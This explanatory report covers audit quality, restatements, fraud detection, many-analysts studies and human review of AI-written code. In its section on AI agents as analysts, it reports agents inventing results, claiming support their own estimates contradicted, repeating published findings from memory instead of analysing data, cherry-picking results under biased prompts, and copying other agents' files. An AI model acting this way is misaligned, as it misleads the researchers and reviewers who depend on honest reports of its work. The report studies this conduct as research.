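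A company's accounts may be correct even if the audit was deficient. After a Part I.A finding, the audit firm often does the missing work, which may support its original opinion or uncover a misstatement. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led the company to correct its accounts. At least 38 of the 39 deficient audits therefore led to no correction. However, some corrections may still follow, and a firm that rechecks its own opinion has an interest in finding that it was right.

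### Whether audits improved in 2025

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved as much as the 2025 results suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. Claude did this calculation and Kramer checked it. A standard significance test on the firms' results gives about 1 in 10,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

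Kramer points out that the SEC, the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge findings before publication, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings, though he admits this is speculation. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

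The new board can't have caused all of the improvement, since preliminary results already pointed to one before its members took office in February 2026, and the decline from 26% to 20% came even earlier. However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in the 2025 survey by an international group of audit regulators. The 8% may therefore reflect better auditing, more lenient inspection, or both, and the published reports aren't enough to tell which.

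### Accounts corrected after publication

A company that finds an error in its published accounts may have to correct them by issuing a restatement. Accountants call a restatement "Big R" if the error was material to the old accounts, so investors should no longer rely on them. In a "little r" restatement, the error was too small to matter in the earlier accounts, but correcting all of it in the current year would distort that year's results. For example, a company with a $5 million materiality threshold might overstate its profit by $1 million a year for six years. No single year is materially wrong, but subtracting $6 million from the next year's profit would make that year's accounts misleading.

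According to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, companies issued 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest number in 20 years. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* counts 5,793 between 2013 and 2022. Of these, 1,352 were serious and 4,441 minor, according to NACD, an association of company directors. The share that were serious fell from 28% to 18% over the first seven years, then rose to 38% in 2022.

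Companies classify their own errors, and executives may prefer to call a serious one minor. Intelligize's *Companies Less Likely to Do “Big R” Financial Restatements* cites a study in which the SEC questioned 116 of more than 2,700 accounting errors from 2009 to 2015, so most classifications probably receive little outside scrutiny. The SEC now requires companies to recover executive bonuses that were based on wrong figures. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that this applies to restatements for both serious and minor errors, so executives can't keep such a bonus just by classifying the error as minor.

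Many restated accounts had never been through a full audit, because US companies also publish quarterly figures and only their annual accounts need a full audit. According to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*, annual reports made up a little over 40% of US companies' restatements in the years after 2021. US companies issued 339 of the 391 restatements in 2025, and foreign companies issued the other 52. If that share stayed about the same, around 140 of those 339 corrected audited accounts.

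### What a new auditor finds

The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) reports that about 3% of companies issued a serious restatement each year between 2005 and 2024. Of these companies, 29% had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies. This implies a yearly rate of serious restatements of about 8% for companies that had recently changed auditors and 2.4% for the rest.

A new auditor may notice errors that the previous one missed or had come to accept. But companies with accounting problems may also be more likely to change auditors, so new auditors might find more errors even if they are no better at detecting them.

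In May 2024 the SEC barred BF Borgers from auditing public companies. The ban helps to separate these explanations because it forced the firm's clients to find new auditors whether or not they had problems of their own. Jenkins (2025), in *Restatements*, reports that former BF Borgers clients accounted for 41 of the 479 restatements in an earlier count for 2024, and for most of the increase from 434 in 2023. Some of these errors were found when the new auditors repeated BF Borgers' work.

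This is good evidence that a second auditor can find errors in accounts that the first auditor approved. It is weaker evidence about how many errors a second auditor would find after an ordinary audit, because BF Borgers' work was unusually poor and companies with weak accounts may have been more likely to hire the firm.

### Who discovers fraud

External auditors were the first to detect at most 3% of the frauds in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The ACFE asked its members about cases they had investigated, and analysed 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation, found 15%, and managers found 13% through reviews.

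The 3% is not a detection rate for audits. Most of the frauds involved theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, with a median loss of $100,000, far below the materiality threshold at a large company. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which audits are most directly meant to catch. If all the frauds that external auditors detected first had been of this kind, auditors would have been first to detect up to half of the false-statement frauds. Some were surely of other kinds, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on which frauds are included.

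The cases are also not a random sample, because investigators chose which ones to report and undiscovered frauds are missing. Some of the organisations may not have had an external audit. Employees are present all year and may report a fraud before the auditor arrives. If an auditor notices false figures and the company quietly corrects them, a fraud examiner may never hear about it.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

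Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in Asian bank accounts that trustees managed. The money did not exist. EY had approved the company's accounts for about a decade, most recently those for 2018.

An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank directly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had not done this for three years with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, which were not an independent check because they came from the people whose claims EY was supposed to test.

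Journalists at the *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years. After they published documents in 2019 that suggested some of its business was fake, the company's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the cash or most of the profits from the disputed business. By then, Wirecard claimed the money was in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said in June that the documents showing the deposits were false, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

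EY said the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world, and was designed to deceive auditors. That is a fair defence for missing the forgeries, but a weaker one for not asking the Singapore bank, since auditors ask banks directly to avoid relying on documents that may be forged. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

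Wirecard was an extreme case, but auditors of other companies have also failed to get confirmation from outsiders. The PCAOB's examples of deficient audits in 2024 include teams that neither asked customers to confirm how much they owed the company nor explained why asking was unnecessary.

### Errors corrected before publication

The public mostly sees the errors that auditors miss, because a company can correct the ones they find before anyone outside sees the accounts. US auditors have to tell the company's audit committee about significant corrections, but the committee doesn't have to publish them.

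Researchers could get closer to a detection rate if audit firms gave them lists of the errors corrected during each audit, which they could compare with later restatements. This comparison would still miss errors that nobody found. To include those, researchers would need to ask auditors to check accounts with planted errors, as others have done with spreadsheets and manuscripts.

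## Many teams analysing the same data

Analyses of the same data can disagree even when none contains an error, because analysts make different defensible choices. In a *many-analysts study*, organisers give one dataset and one question to many independent teams and compare their answers. The spread of answers shows how much a result depends on who did the analysis, which nobody can judge from a single report.

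### Soccer referees and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

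The organisers compared the results as odds ratios, where 1 means that players with the darkest and lightest skin have the same odds of a red card. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If players with the lightest skin got four red cards per 1,000 games, those with the darkest would get 3.6 by the lowest estimate, 5.2 by the median and 11.6 by the highest. Twenty teams (69%) found that players with darker skin got significantly more red cards, and the other nine found no significant difference.

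The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, and the two highest were very imprecise. The estimate of 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66 and was not statistically significant, while another team's estimate of 1.03 was significant.

The 29 teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs about referees readily explained the differences in results. Other analysts' ratings of the quality of each analysis did not explain them either.

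After the first round of analysis, the teams also reviewed each other's work. Each team received comments from about five others, who had seen a description of its methods but not its results. The teams could then change their approach. Silberzahn and colleagues expected this to bring the results closer together if it had any effect, but the final estimates still ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

Comparing results led the teams to a more specific problem, much as mismatched outputs help locate errors in double programming. Some teams had controlled for each player's club and league, but the dataset recorded only the club and league at the time of data collection, while the red cards came from whole careers. One team leader noticed that these controls might explain several of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these controls to rerun their models without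 them, and let each team choose which version to keep.

### Brain scans, immigration and financial markets

In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses with the same set of brain scans. No two teams processed the scans the same way. On average, about 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis had a significant effect. Part of the disagreement came from differences in the software they used, how much they smoothed the images and how they corrected for multiple tests. Some teams reached opposite answers even though their maps of brain activity were very similar halfway through the analysis, so later decisions, such as where to set the significance threshold, also mattered.

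Nate Breznau and co-workers gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as help for the unemployed. The teams' estimates pointed in both directions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) drew 20 of the teams at random and found that 22.1% of their estimates were significantly negative and 19.4% significantly positive. The teams' conclusions differed less than their estimates, with only eight of 72 teams concluding that immigration reduces support.

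The cause of the spread is unclear. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, 15 of the most influential modelling choices explained only about 2% of the variation among a team's own estimates. A later re-analysis linked the results to the researchers' views on immigration. Teams with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

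In the finance study, published in 2024, Albert Menkveld and co-workers had 164 teams test six hypotheses about a financial market, such as whether it had become more efficient. They used the term *nonstandard error* for how much an estimate varies when different teams analyse the same sample. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, note that in this study it was about the same size as the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if one team analysed different random samples.

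Readers normally see only the standard error. If both errors are standard deviations of size s and are independent, the total uncertainty is

√(s² + s²) ≈ 1.4s

An estimate that is two standard errors from zero has a p-value of about .05. Including the nonstandard error raises the p-value to about .16, because the estimate is then only 1.4 units of total uncertainty from zero.

The finance teams revised their work after written comments from reviewers and again after seeing the five highest-rated papers. Nonstandard errors fell by roughly half over the whole process, and they were smaller among higher-rated papers. This looks more encouraging than the soccer study, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the written comments, because teams could also copy methods from the five papers.

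### What one report leaves out

Suppose a journal receives one of the 29 soccer analyses, chosen at random. A reviewer could check every line of code, find no mistakes, and still not know whether most other teams would have agreed. A second reviewer of the same analysis wouldn't know either, but a second analysis could reveal disagreement. If the journal had two of the analyses, there would be a 44% chance that one result was significant and the other was not. With three, the chance that the results were split would be 67%.

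The soccer question may have been unusually contentious, so these percentages don't apply to research in general. In a broader project led by Balazs Aczel, at least five analysts independently re-analysed the data behind each of 100 claims, each from a different published study in the social and behavioural sciences. About 74% of the re-analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only about a third produced nearly the same effect size. The Institute for Replication's project found a similar rate, with roughly 70% of re-analyses supporting the original result, although many of its re-analyses changed only one part of the method.

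### How much comes from vague questions and mistakes

One objection to these studies is that the teams weren't all answering the same question. The soccer teams interpreted their question in at least four ways. Some simply compared dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Others tried to isolate discrimination by comparing players who were alike in position, height and other traits. Some looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few deliberately tried unusual methods to add variety.

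Sociologists later tested how much this mattered by choosing the question about discrimination and running 486 reasonable models on the same data. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. Without two extreme estimates, the original teams' standard deviation falls to about 0.18, so a precise question still reduced the spread by about two thirds.

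That may overstate the effect of the question, because all 486 models used the same type of regression, while the teams had used many types. Making the question precise also did little to settle whether the result was significant, since 68% of the models gave a significant result, almost the same share as among the teams. Even full agreement would not have proved discrimination, because the dataset lacked information such as each player's minutes on the field.

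Some of the soccer teams also made choices that are hard to defend. At least five did not account for the same players and referees appearing many times in the data, the same error as in the trial that counted legs as if they were patients. Four of these teams reported a significant effect. Leaving out every team that made this error barely changes the share that found a significant effect, because about two thirds of the remaining teams also found one.

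The best evidence on tighter instructions comes from a 2025 study by Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues. They asked 146 teams to estimate how a US programme for young immigrants affected employment, and had each team do the task three times. The table shows the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates.

| Instructions | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|
| Few constraints | 3.1 percentage points |
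| Prescribed research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| Prescribed design and cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points |

The spread grew in the second round, largely because some teams did not follow the prescribed design. That is closer to a mistake than to a defensible choice, so mistakes clearly contributed. But even when the teams had the same design and cleaned data, the spread was only about a quarter smaller than in the first round. Vague questions seem to explain a good deal of the disagreement about soccer but much less of it here.

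### AI agents in place of the teams

Many-analysts studies take a lot of work. The finance study took the equivalent of 27 years, while Gao and Xiao ran a similar one with AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. Agents also allow experiments that would be difficult with people, such as having the same analyst repeat an analysis with different instructions and no memory of the previous attempt.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed much of the vagueness in the original soccer study. Another AI system then audited each run and accepted 67%. It rejected runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity.

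The results of the accepted runs still varied widely. In the election data, even the direction of the effect depended on choices such as which variables to control for and whether to combine several elections. Some of this variation may come from mistakes that the AI auditor missed. In a few runs, the agent reported that the data supported the hypothesis when its estimate was in the opposite direction, and the auditor did not consistently catch these errors.

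Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told the agents about the hypothesis. Calling it plausible or implausible had a modest effect on the results, but telling agents to search for supporting evidence had a large effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive prompt than under the sceptical one. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from the two prompts that asked for supporting evidence, but the runs it accepted still showed some of the effect.

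Gao and Xiao used 150 Claude agents to test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the US stock market. The agents disagreed much as the human finance teams had, often because they measured different things. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true if share prices rose. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' volume estimates.

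The agents tried fewer methods than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the approach based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Agents built on the same model also tended to make the same choices. All the Claude Opus agents chose one type of measure for market efficiency, while 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose another. If an analyst runs one model several times and gets consistent answers, the answers may therefore agree because the model tends to make the same choices, and not because the result is robust.

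AI peer review hardly reduced the disagreement. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and 42% of the agents then changed one of their measures, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle and 36% moved away from it.

The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but they seem to have been copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a good reason to prefer one measure, most switches should have been in the same direction. In early trials, some agents had found and copied other agents' files, until Gao and Xiao isolated them from each other.

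Copying may also explain part of the drop in disagreement among the human finance teams, so that drop doesn't show that people respond better to criticism than AI agents do.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. The table compares their results with those of human teams. Its percentages give each team or run equal weight.

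| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams or runs sampled | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 (full study) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human range, though Claude Code found far fewer significantly positive effects. Its estimates differed significantly from the human ones on three of the seven survey outcomes. The agents could search the web, where the human study's results were available, so their estimates may not be entirely independent of those results. Some agents in Bertran and colleagues' early runs repeated the published soccer findings from memory instead of analysing the data.

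When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported it rose from two to 18 out of 20. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. In 12 of the 20 runs, Claude Code's plan had no rule for deciding whether the hypothesis was supported, and at least ten of those 12 runs concluded that it was. The number of Codex runs that supported the hypothesis rose only from three to five. A reviewer who checked only Claude Code's regressions could have found them sound and missed that the conclusion did not follow from them.

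### Where the AI studies conflict

The studies disagree about whether AI agents use a narrower range of methods than people. Gao and Xiao found that they do, while Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies counted. Claude Code ran about 53 models per attempt, compared with about 16 for a human team, but many of the extra models were small variations on a preferred one.

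Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the choices behind each model. On a scale where 1 means identical, a typical pair of Codex's models scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for a pair from the human teams or from Claude Code. By this measure, Codex's choices were clearly less varied than the human teams', and Claude Code's were about as varied. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of country samples than the human teams. The evidence that agents use a narrower range of methods is fairly good for some agents and some choices, but not for all.

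The results on biased prompts also seem to conflict. In Bertran and colleagues' study, asking agents to look for support changed the reported p-values as well as the conclusions, whereas in Alizadeh and colleagues' study it hardly changed the estimates. This may be partly because Bertran and colleagues recorded one main estimate from each run, while Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate the agents produced. If an agent runs 50 statistical models and reports the most favourable one, its main estimate will change a lot, but the average of all 50 may not change at all. The studies also used different prompts and AI models, which may have contributed. Both found that telling an agent what to believe had much less effect than telling it to look for support.

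A third difference is how much the agents disagreed about the answer. Bertran and colleagues report that agents given identical tasks often reached opposite conclusions, while 35 of Alizadeh and colleagues' 40 ordinary runs found no support for the hypothesis. This may be mainly because the studies asked different questions, since the human teams had also mostly agreed about immigration and split more evenly about red cards.

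### Mapping the alternatives to a published analysis

Gao and Xiao then used agents to show reviewers what other analysts might have found. One agent lists the choices behind a published result, another rejects the alternatives it classifies as invalid, and a third runs the remaining combinations. They tried this on ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten, but the share of valid alternatives that supported a published conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%.

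Five of the papers made a specific claim about their methods or the robustness of their results that their own data did not support. One stated that calculating standard errors differently did not change the results, but every main result lost significance when the agents tried it. Referees could have found this only by running the alternative calculation themselves.

These percentages depend on which alternatives the agents accept as valid. For one paper, none of the combinations supported the published conclusion under the significance test the first model chose, but 38% did under the test a second model preferred. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with another company's model, it reached the same overall conclusion on only six of the ten papers. They had not chosen all the papers at random, and they don't know how often the method raises false alarms. For now, its results are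 more useful for helping a referee decide which choices to question than for judging whether a paper is wrong.

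## How people review code written by AI or labelled as AI-written

The AI agents that re-analysed the soccer and immigration data wrote code to do it, and somebody has to decide whether to trust such code, as programmers already do every day. On GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, a contributor submits a change as a *pull request*, which other people can review before the project merges it into the shared code.

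Reviewers might treat AI code differently because they know that an AI wrote it, or because the code itself is different. Experimenters can isolate the effect of knowing by changing the *authorship label*, a note on who wrote the code, while keeping the code the same. Project records show how people review real AI code, but the code, the label and the type of task all vary at once. Neither the experiments nor the records measure the share of real defects that reviewers catch. In older experiments with planted bugs, one programmer working alone caught roughly 20% to 40% of the bugs in human-written code, but none of these studies provides an equivalent figure for AI code.

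### Accepting an incorrect revision

When a reviewer objects to some lines of code on GitHub, someone can propose a replacement, which others accept or reject with one click. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which 385 participants each reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The researchers also took into account whether the revision was correct.

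They distinguished *over-compliance*, which means accepting an incorrect revision, from *under-compliance*, which means rejecting a correct one. In the formula for the share of passed work that is still wrong, the rate of over-compliance among incorrect revisions is 1 − d, and the rate of under-compliance among correct ones is f. The experiment therefore comes closer to measuring detection than studies that measure only reviewers' opinions of the code.

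Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The human or AI label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. There was also no statistical evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity, for example by making people more careful with complex code from an AI.

The label could still have a moderate effect. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, split equally between the labels, that would be about 96 people per label. If roughly half of those people accepted the revision by mistake, the acceptance rates for the two labels would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a drop in wrong acceptances from 50% to 42% caused by the AI label.

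The effect of complexity may matter more in practice. If AI agents write more complicated code than people do for the same task, reviewers could approve more of the agents' mistakes even if they ignore the label. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that agents' code is more complicated. Among the 8,985 suggestions it measured, all adopted by open-source projects during review, those from AI agents increased the size and complexity of the code significantly more than those from people.

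The projects adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, so developers may have ignored many of the AI suggestions rather than examined them and found them wrong.

### More time on the same code

An eye-tracking study suggests that an AI label can make people spend longer on code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, which came from two open-source projects, in versions that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labelled some passages as written by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw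 the same passage without it.

Participants' eyes rested on the passages labelled as AI-written for up to 60% longer, and the increase was largest for more complex code. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, because longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. The jumps were similar in length with and without the label, so the researchers concluded that it did not change how thoroughly participants reviewed the code.

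The extra time may have come from how the code was presented rather than from distrust of AI. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, either as background or to check that the code matched it. The researchers had also highlighted the labelled passages, which may have drawn attention to them. A simple note that an AI wrote the code, without the prompt or highlighting, might have had a smaller effect.

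Spending longer on the code may have helped participants find more errors, as it seems to have done for Panko's spreadsheet inspectors. Khojah and colleagues also cite a study in which programmers who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four of their own files, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not count the faults participants found, which would have given a detection rate with and without the label.

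An earlier experiment by Tang and co-workers provides some evidence that knowing code is AI-written helps people check and repair it. They gave 28 students AI-written code to check and repair, and varied whether the students knew where it came from. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowing this increased some kinds of checking and improved some measures of performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it also increased mental workload. The students repaired short pieces of code, so the benefit might not carry over to a reviewer who has to approve or reject a large change.

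### Opinions of the code and its author

An AI label could also lower reviewers' opinion of the code. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four short pieces of code in late 2025, for 1,788 reviews in total. The researchers randomly varied whether a message with each piece said the author had used AI, and whether it came from a junior or a very senior engineer.

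The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of the author or the number of comments. Engineers rated authors who had used AI 0.07 standard deviations less competent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The author's seniority affected perceived competence about five times as much. Reviewers also rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, although they left about as many comments.

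The researchers did not highlight the disclosure or check whether each reviewer had read it, so some may have missed it. At least some did notice it, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the disclosure, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it.

Three of the four pieces of code contained a total of eight planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues counted reviewers' comments, not the bugs they identified. Most of the issues that reviewers raised at Lucent were not true defects, so detection rates could differ even when the numbers of comments were equal. Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

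Earlier studies had found a penalty for work that involved a machine. Butler and colleagues describe three of them:

- Huang and co-workers found that programmers rejected code changes more often when a label attributed them to a machine. The study had 37 participants and took place before modern language models, and Rahman and colleagues describe the effect as small.
- Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on tasks that ranged from analytics to creative writing. People trusted others less if they disclosed that they had used AI, even if they had used it only for proofreading.
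- Gai and co-workers found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations.

Familiarity with AI may explain why the Microsoft study found no such penalty. In the Chinese company, reviewers who had not adopted AI rated its users 0.46 standard deviations lower, but reviewers who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants had used AI to generate code. If the same two penalties applied there, the average would be

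0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46 ≈ 0.03

standard deviations, which is too small for the study to detect. However, nobody randomly assigned the reviewers to use AI. People who distrust AI are presumably less likely to adopt it and more likely to mark down colleagues who do, so experience with AI may not have removed the penalty.

Butler and colleagues also suggest that the wording could matter. Huang's label described a machine that worked alone, while Microsoft's disclosure named a human author who had used AI and remained responsible for the code. But Singh and colleagues attributed the revision to an AI and also found no supported effect, which makes this explanation less convincing.

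Reviewers who trust AI code less don't necessarily review it better. They may reject more of the faulty changes, more of the sound ones, or both.

### Pull requests that nobody reviews

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI pull requests on GitHub and found that 61.4% had no review. A person reviewed only 15.9% of them, and AI systems did most of the reviewing.

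People's pull requests often go unreviewed too. The table compares them with AI-written ones in projects where the researchers had examples of both. All rows except the first two are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| In the same projects | AI pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had a review from a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
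| Had reviews only from people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments per pull request, without commands to AI agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

In these projects, AI pull requests were slightly more likely than human ones to get a review and about as likely to get one from a person. The 61.4% figure is so high mainly because 74% of AI pull requests in the other projects had no review. There were no human pull requests from those projects for comparison, so reviewers there may have neglected everyone's work.

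About a third of the human comments on AI pull requests were instructions to an AI agent or another automated tool, compared with 6% on human pull requests. The remaining comments include short remarks such as "thanks", so not all of them are signs of careful review.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, started from the same collection of AI pull requests, but separated those that AI agents submitted through their own accounts, which plainly came from AI, from those that people submitted after working with AI. Among merged pull requests, 1.7% of the agents' own had no review or comment from another person, compared with 79.0% of those from people working with AI and 19.8% of those from people working without it.

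The 79.0% is surprising because many of these contributors had no earlier code in the project. Among newcomers' merged pull requests, 87% of those made with AI received no outside comment or review, compared with 23% of those made without it. Projects merged the newcomers' AI pull requests in about four hours on average, and their other pull requests in almost four days.

Gao and colleagues did not compare the tasks, and they suggest people may have used AI mainly for easy ones. Contributors with more than one username could also have looked like newcomers. Some contributors may have been free to merge their own work, in which case the lack of review would be weak evidence of how people judge AI code.

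*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI pull requests that went unreviewed also fell, from over 50% at the start of the study to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. In the typical project, the share was near zero for both groups in every month, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed work. But projects merged AI pull requests faster than human ones in every month.

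*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a smaller gap in leading open-source AI projects. Merged AI pull requests were 3 to 12 percentage points less likely than other merged pull requests to have had a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 points. Weighting the results by contributor left no consistent gap.

A few very active contributors can produce this pattern. Suppose nine people each submit ten AI pull requests and get 90% of them reviewed, while a tenth submits 410 and gets 70% reviewed. The overall rate is about 74%, but the average contributor's rate is 88%. A project could therefore have a low review rate for AI code even though most contributors' AI code gets as much review as their other work. The unreviewed code is still in the project, though, so the overall rate better shows how much AI code nobody has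 checked.

### Longer conversations

When people do comment on AI code, their conversations tend to be slightly longer. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people's reviews of AI code had 11.8% more rounds than their reviews of human code. If an ordinary conversation has two rounds, that is about one extra round in every four conversations.

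The extra rounds are weak evidence of closer review, partly because AI agents reply to comments, which prolongs the conversation. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing AI code. The comparison also leaves out pull requests that received no comments, so conversations could be longer even if people review a smaller share of AI code.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether a conversation led to a related change that remained in the merged code. This happened more often when people reviewed human code than in conversations that involved AI agents as authors or reviewers. A change is better evidence of a useful comment than another reply is, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer found an error, since it may only improve the style.

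### What reviewers say they would do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. The researchers report the results in *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The table gives some of the answers.

| Practitioners who said they would | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
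|---|---|---|
| Accept a documentation change without further explanation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Block approval if they still had doubts | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For all eight types of change in the survey, including documentation, respondents were less willing to accept an AI's work without more explanation. Overall, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

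Rahman and colleagues treat the differences in willingness to accept unexplained changes as upper bounds, because the wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated them. The answers are compatible with the label experiments, because the experiments kept the code the same, while respondents were thinking of AI pull requests in general, which may contain worse code or have an author who can't explain it.

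People also describe their own reviews inaccurately. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 participants said the AI label had not changed their criteria, although participants generally spent longer on the labelled code. Butler and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture but only 2% said they had. The survey is therefore better evidence of what reviewers want from AI authors than of how carefully they check the code.

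### Rejected patches and later fixes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All of the changes had passed automated tests. According to LeadDev, the maintainers approved 68% of the human changes that were known to be good, but would have rejected between half and two thirds of the AI changes, depending on the model. Labels can't explain this difference, because the changes had none.

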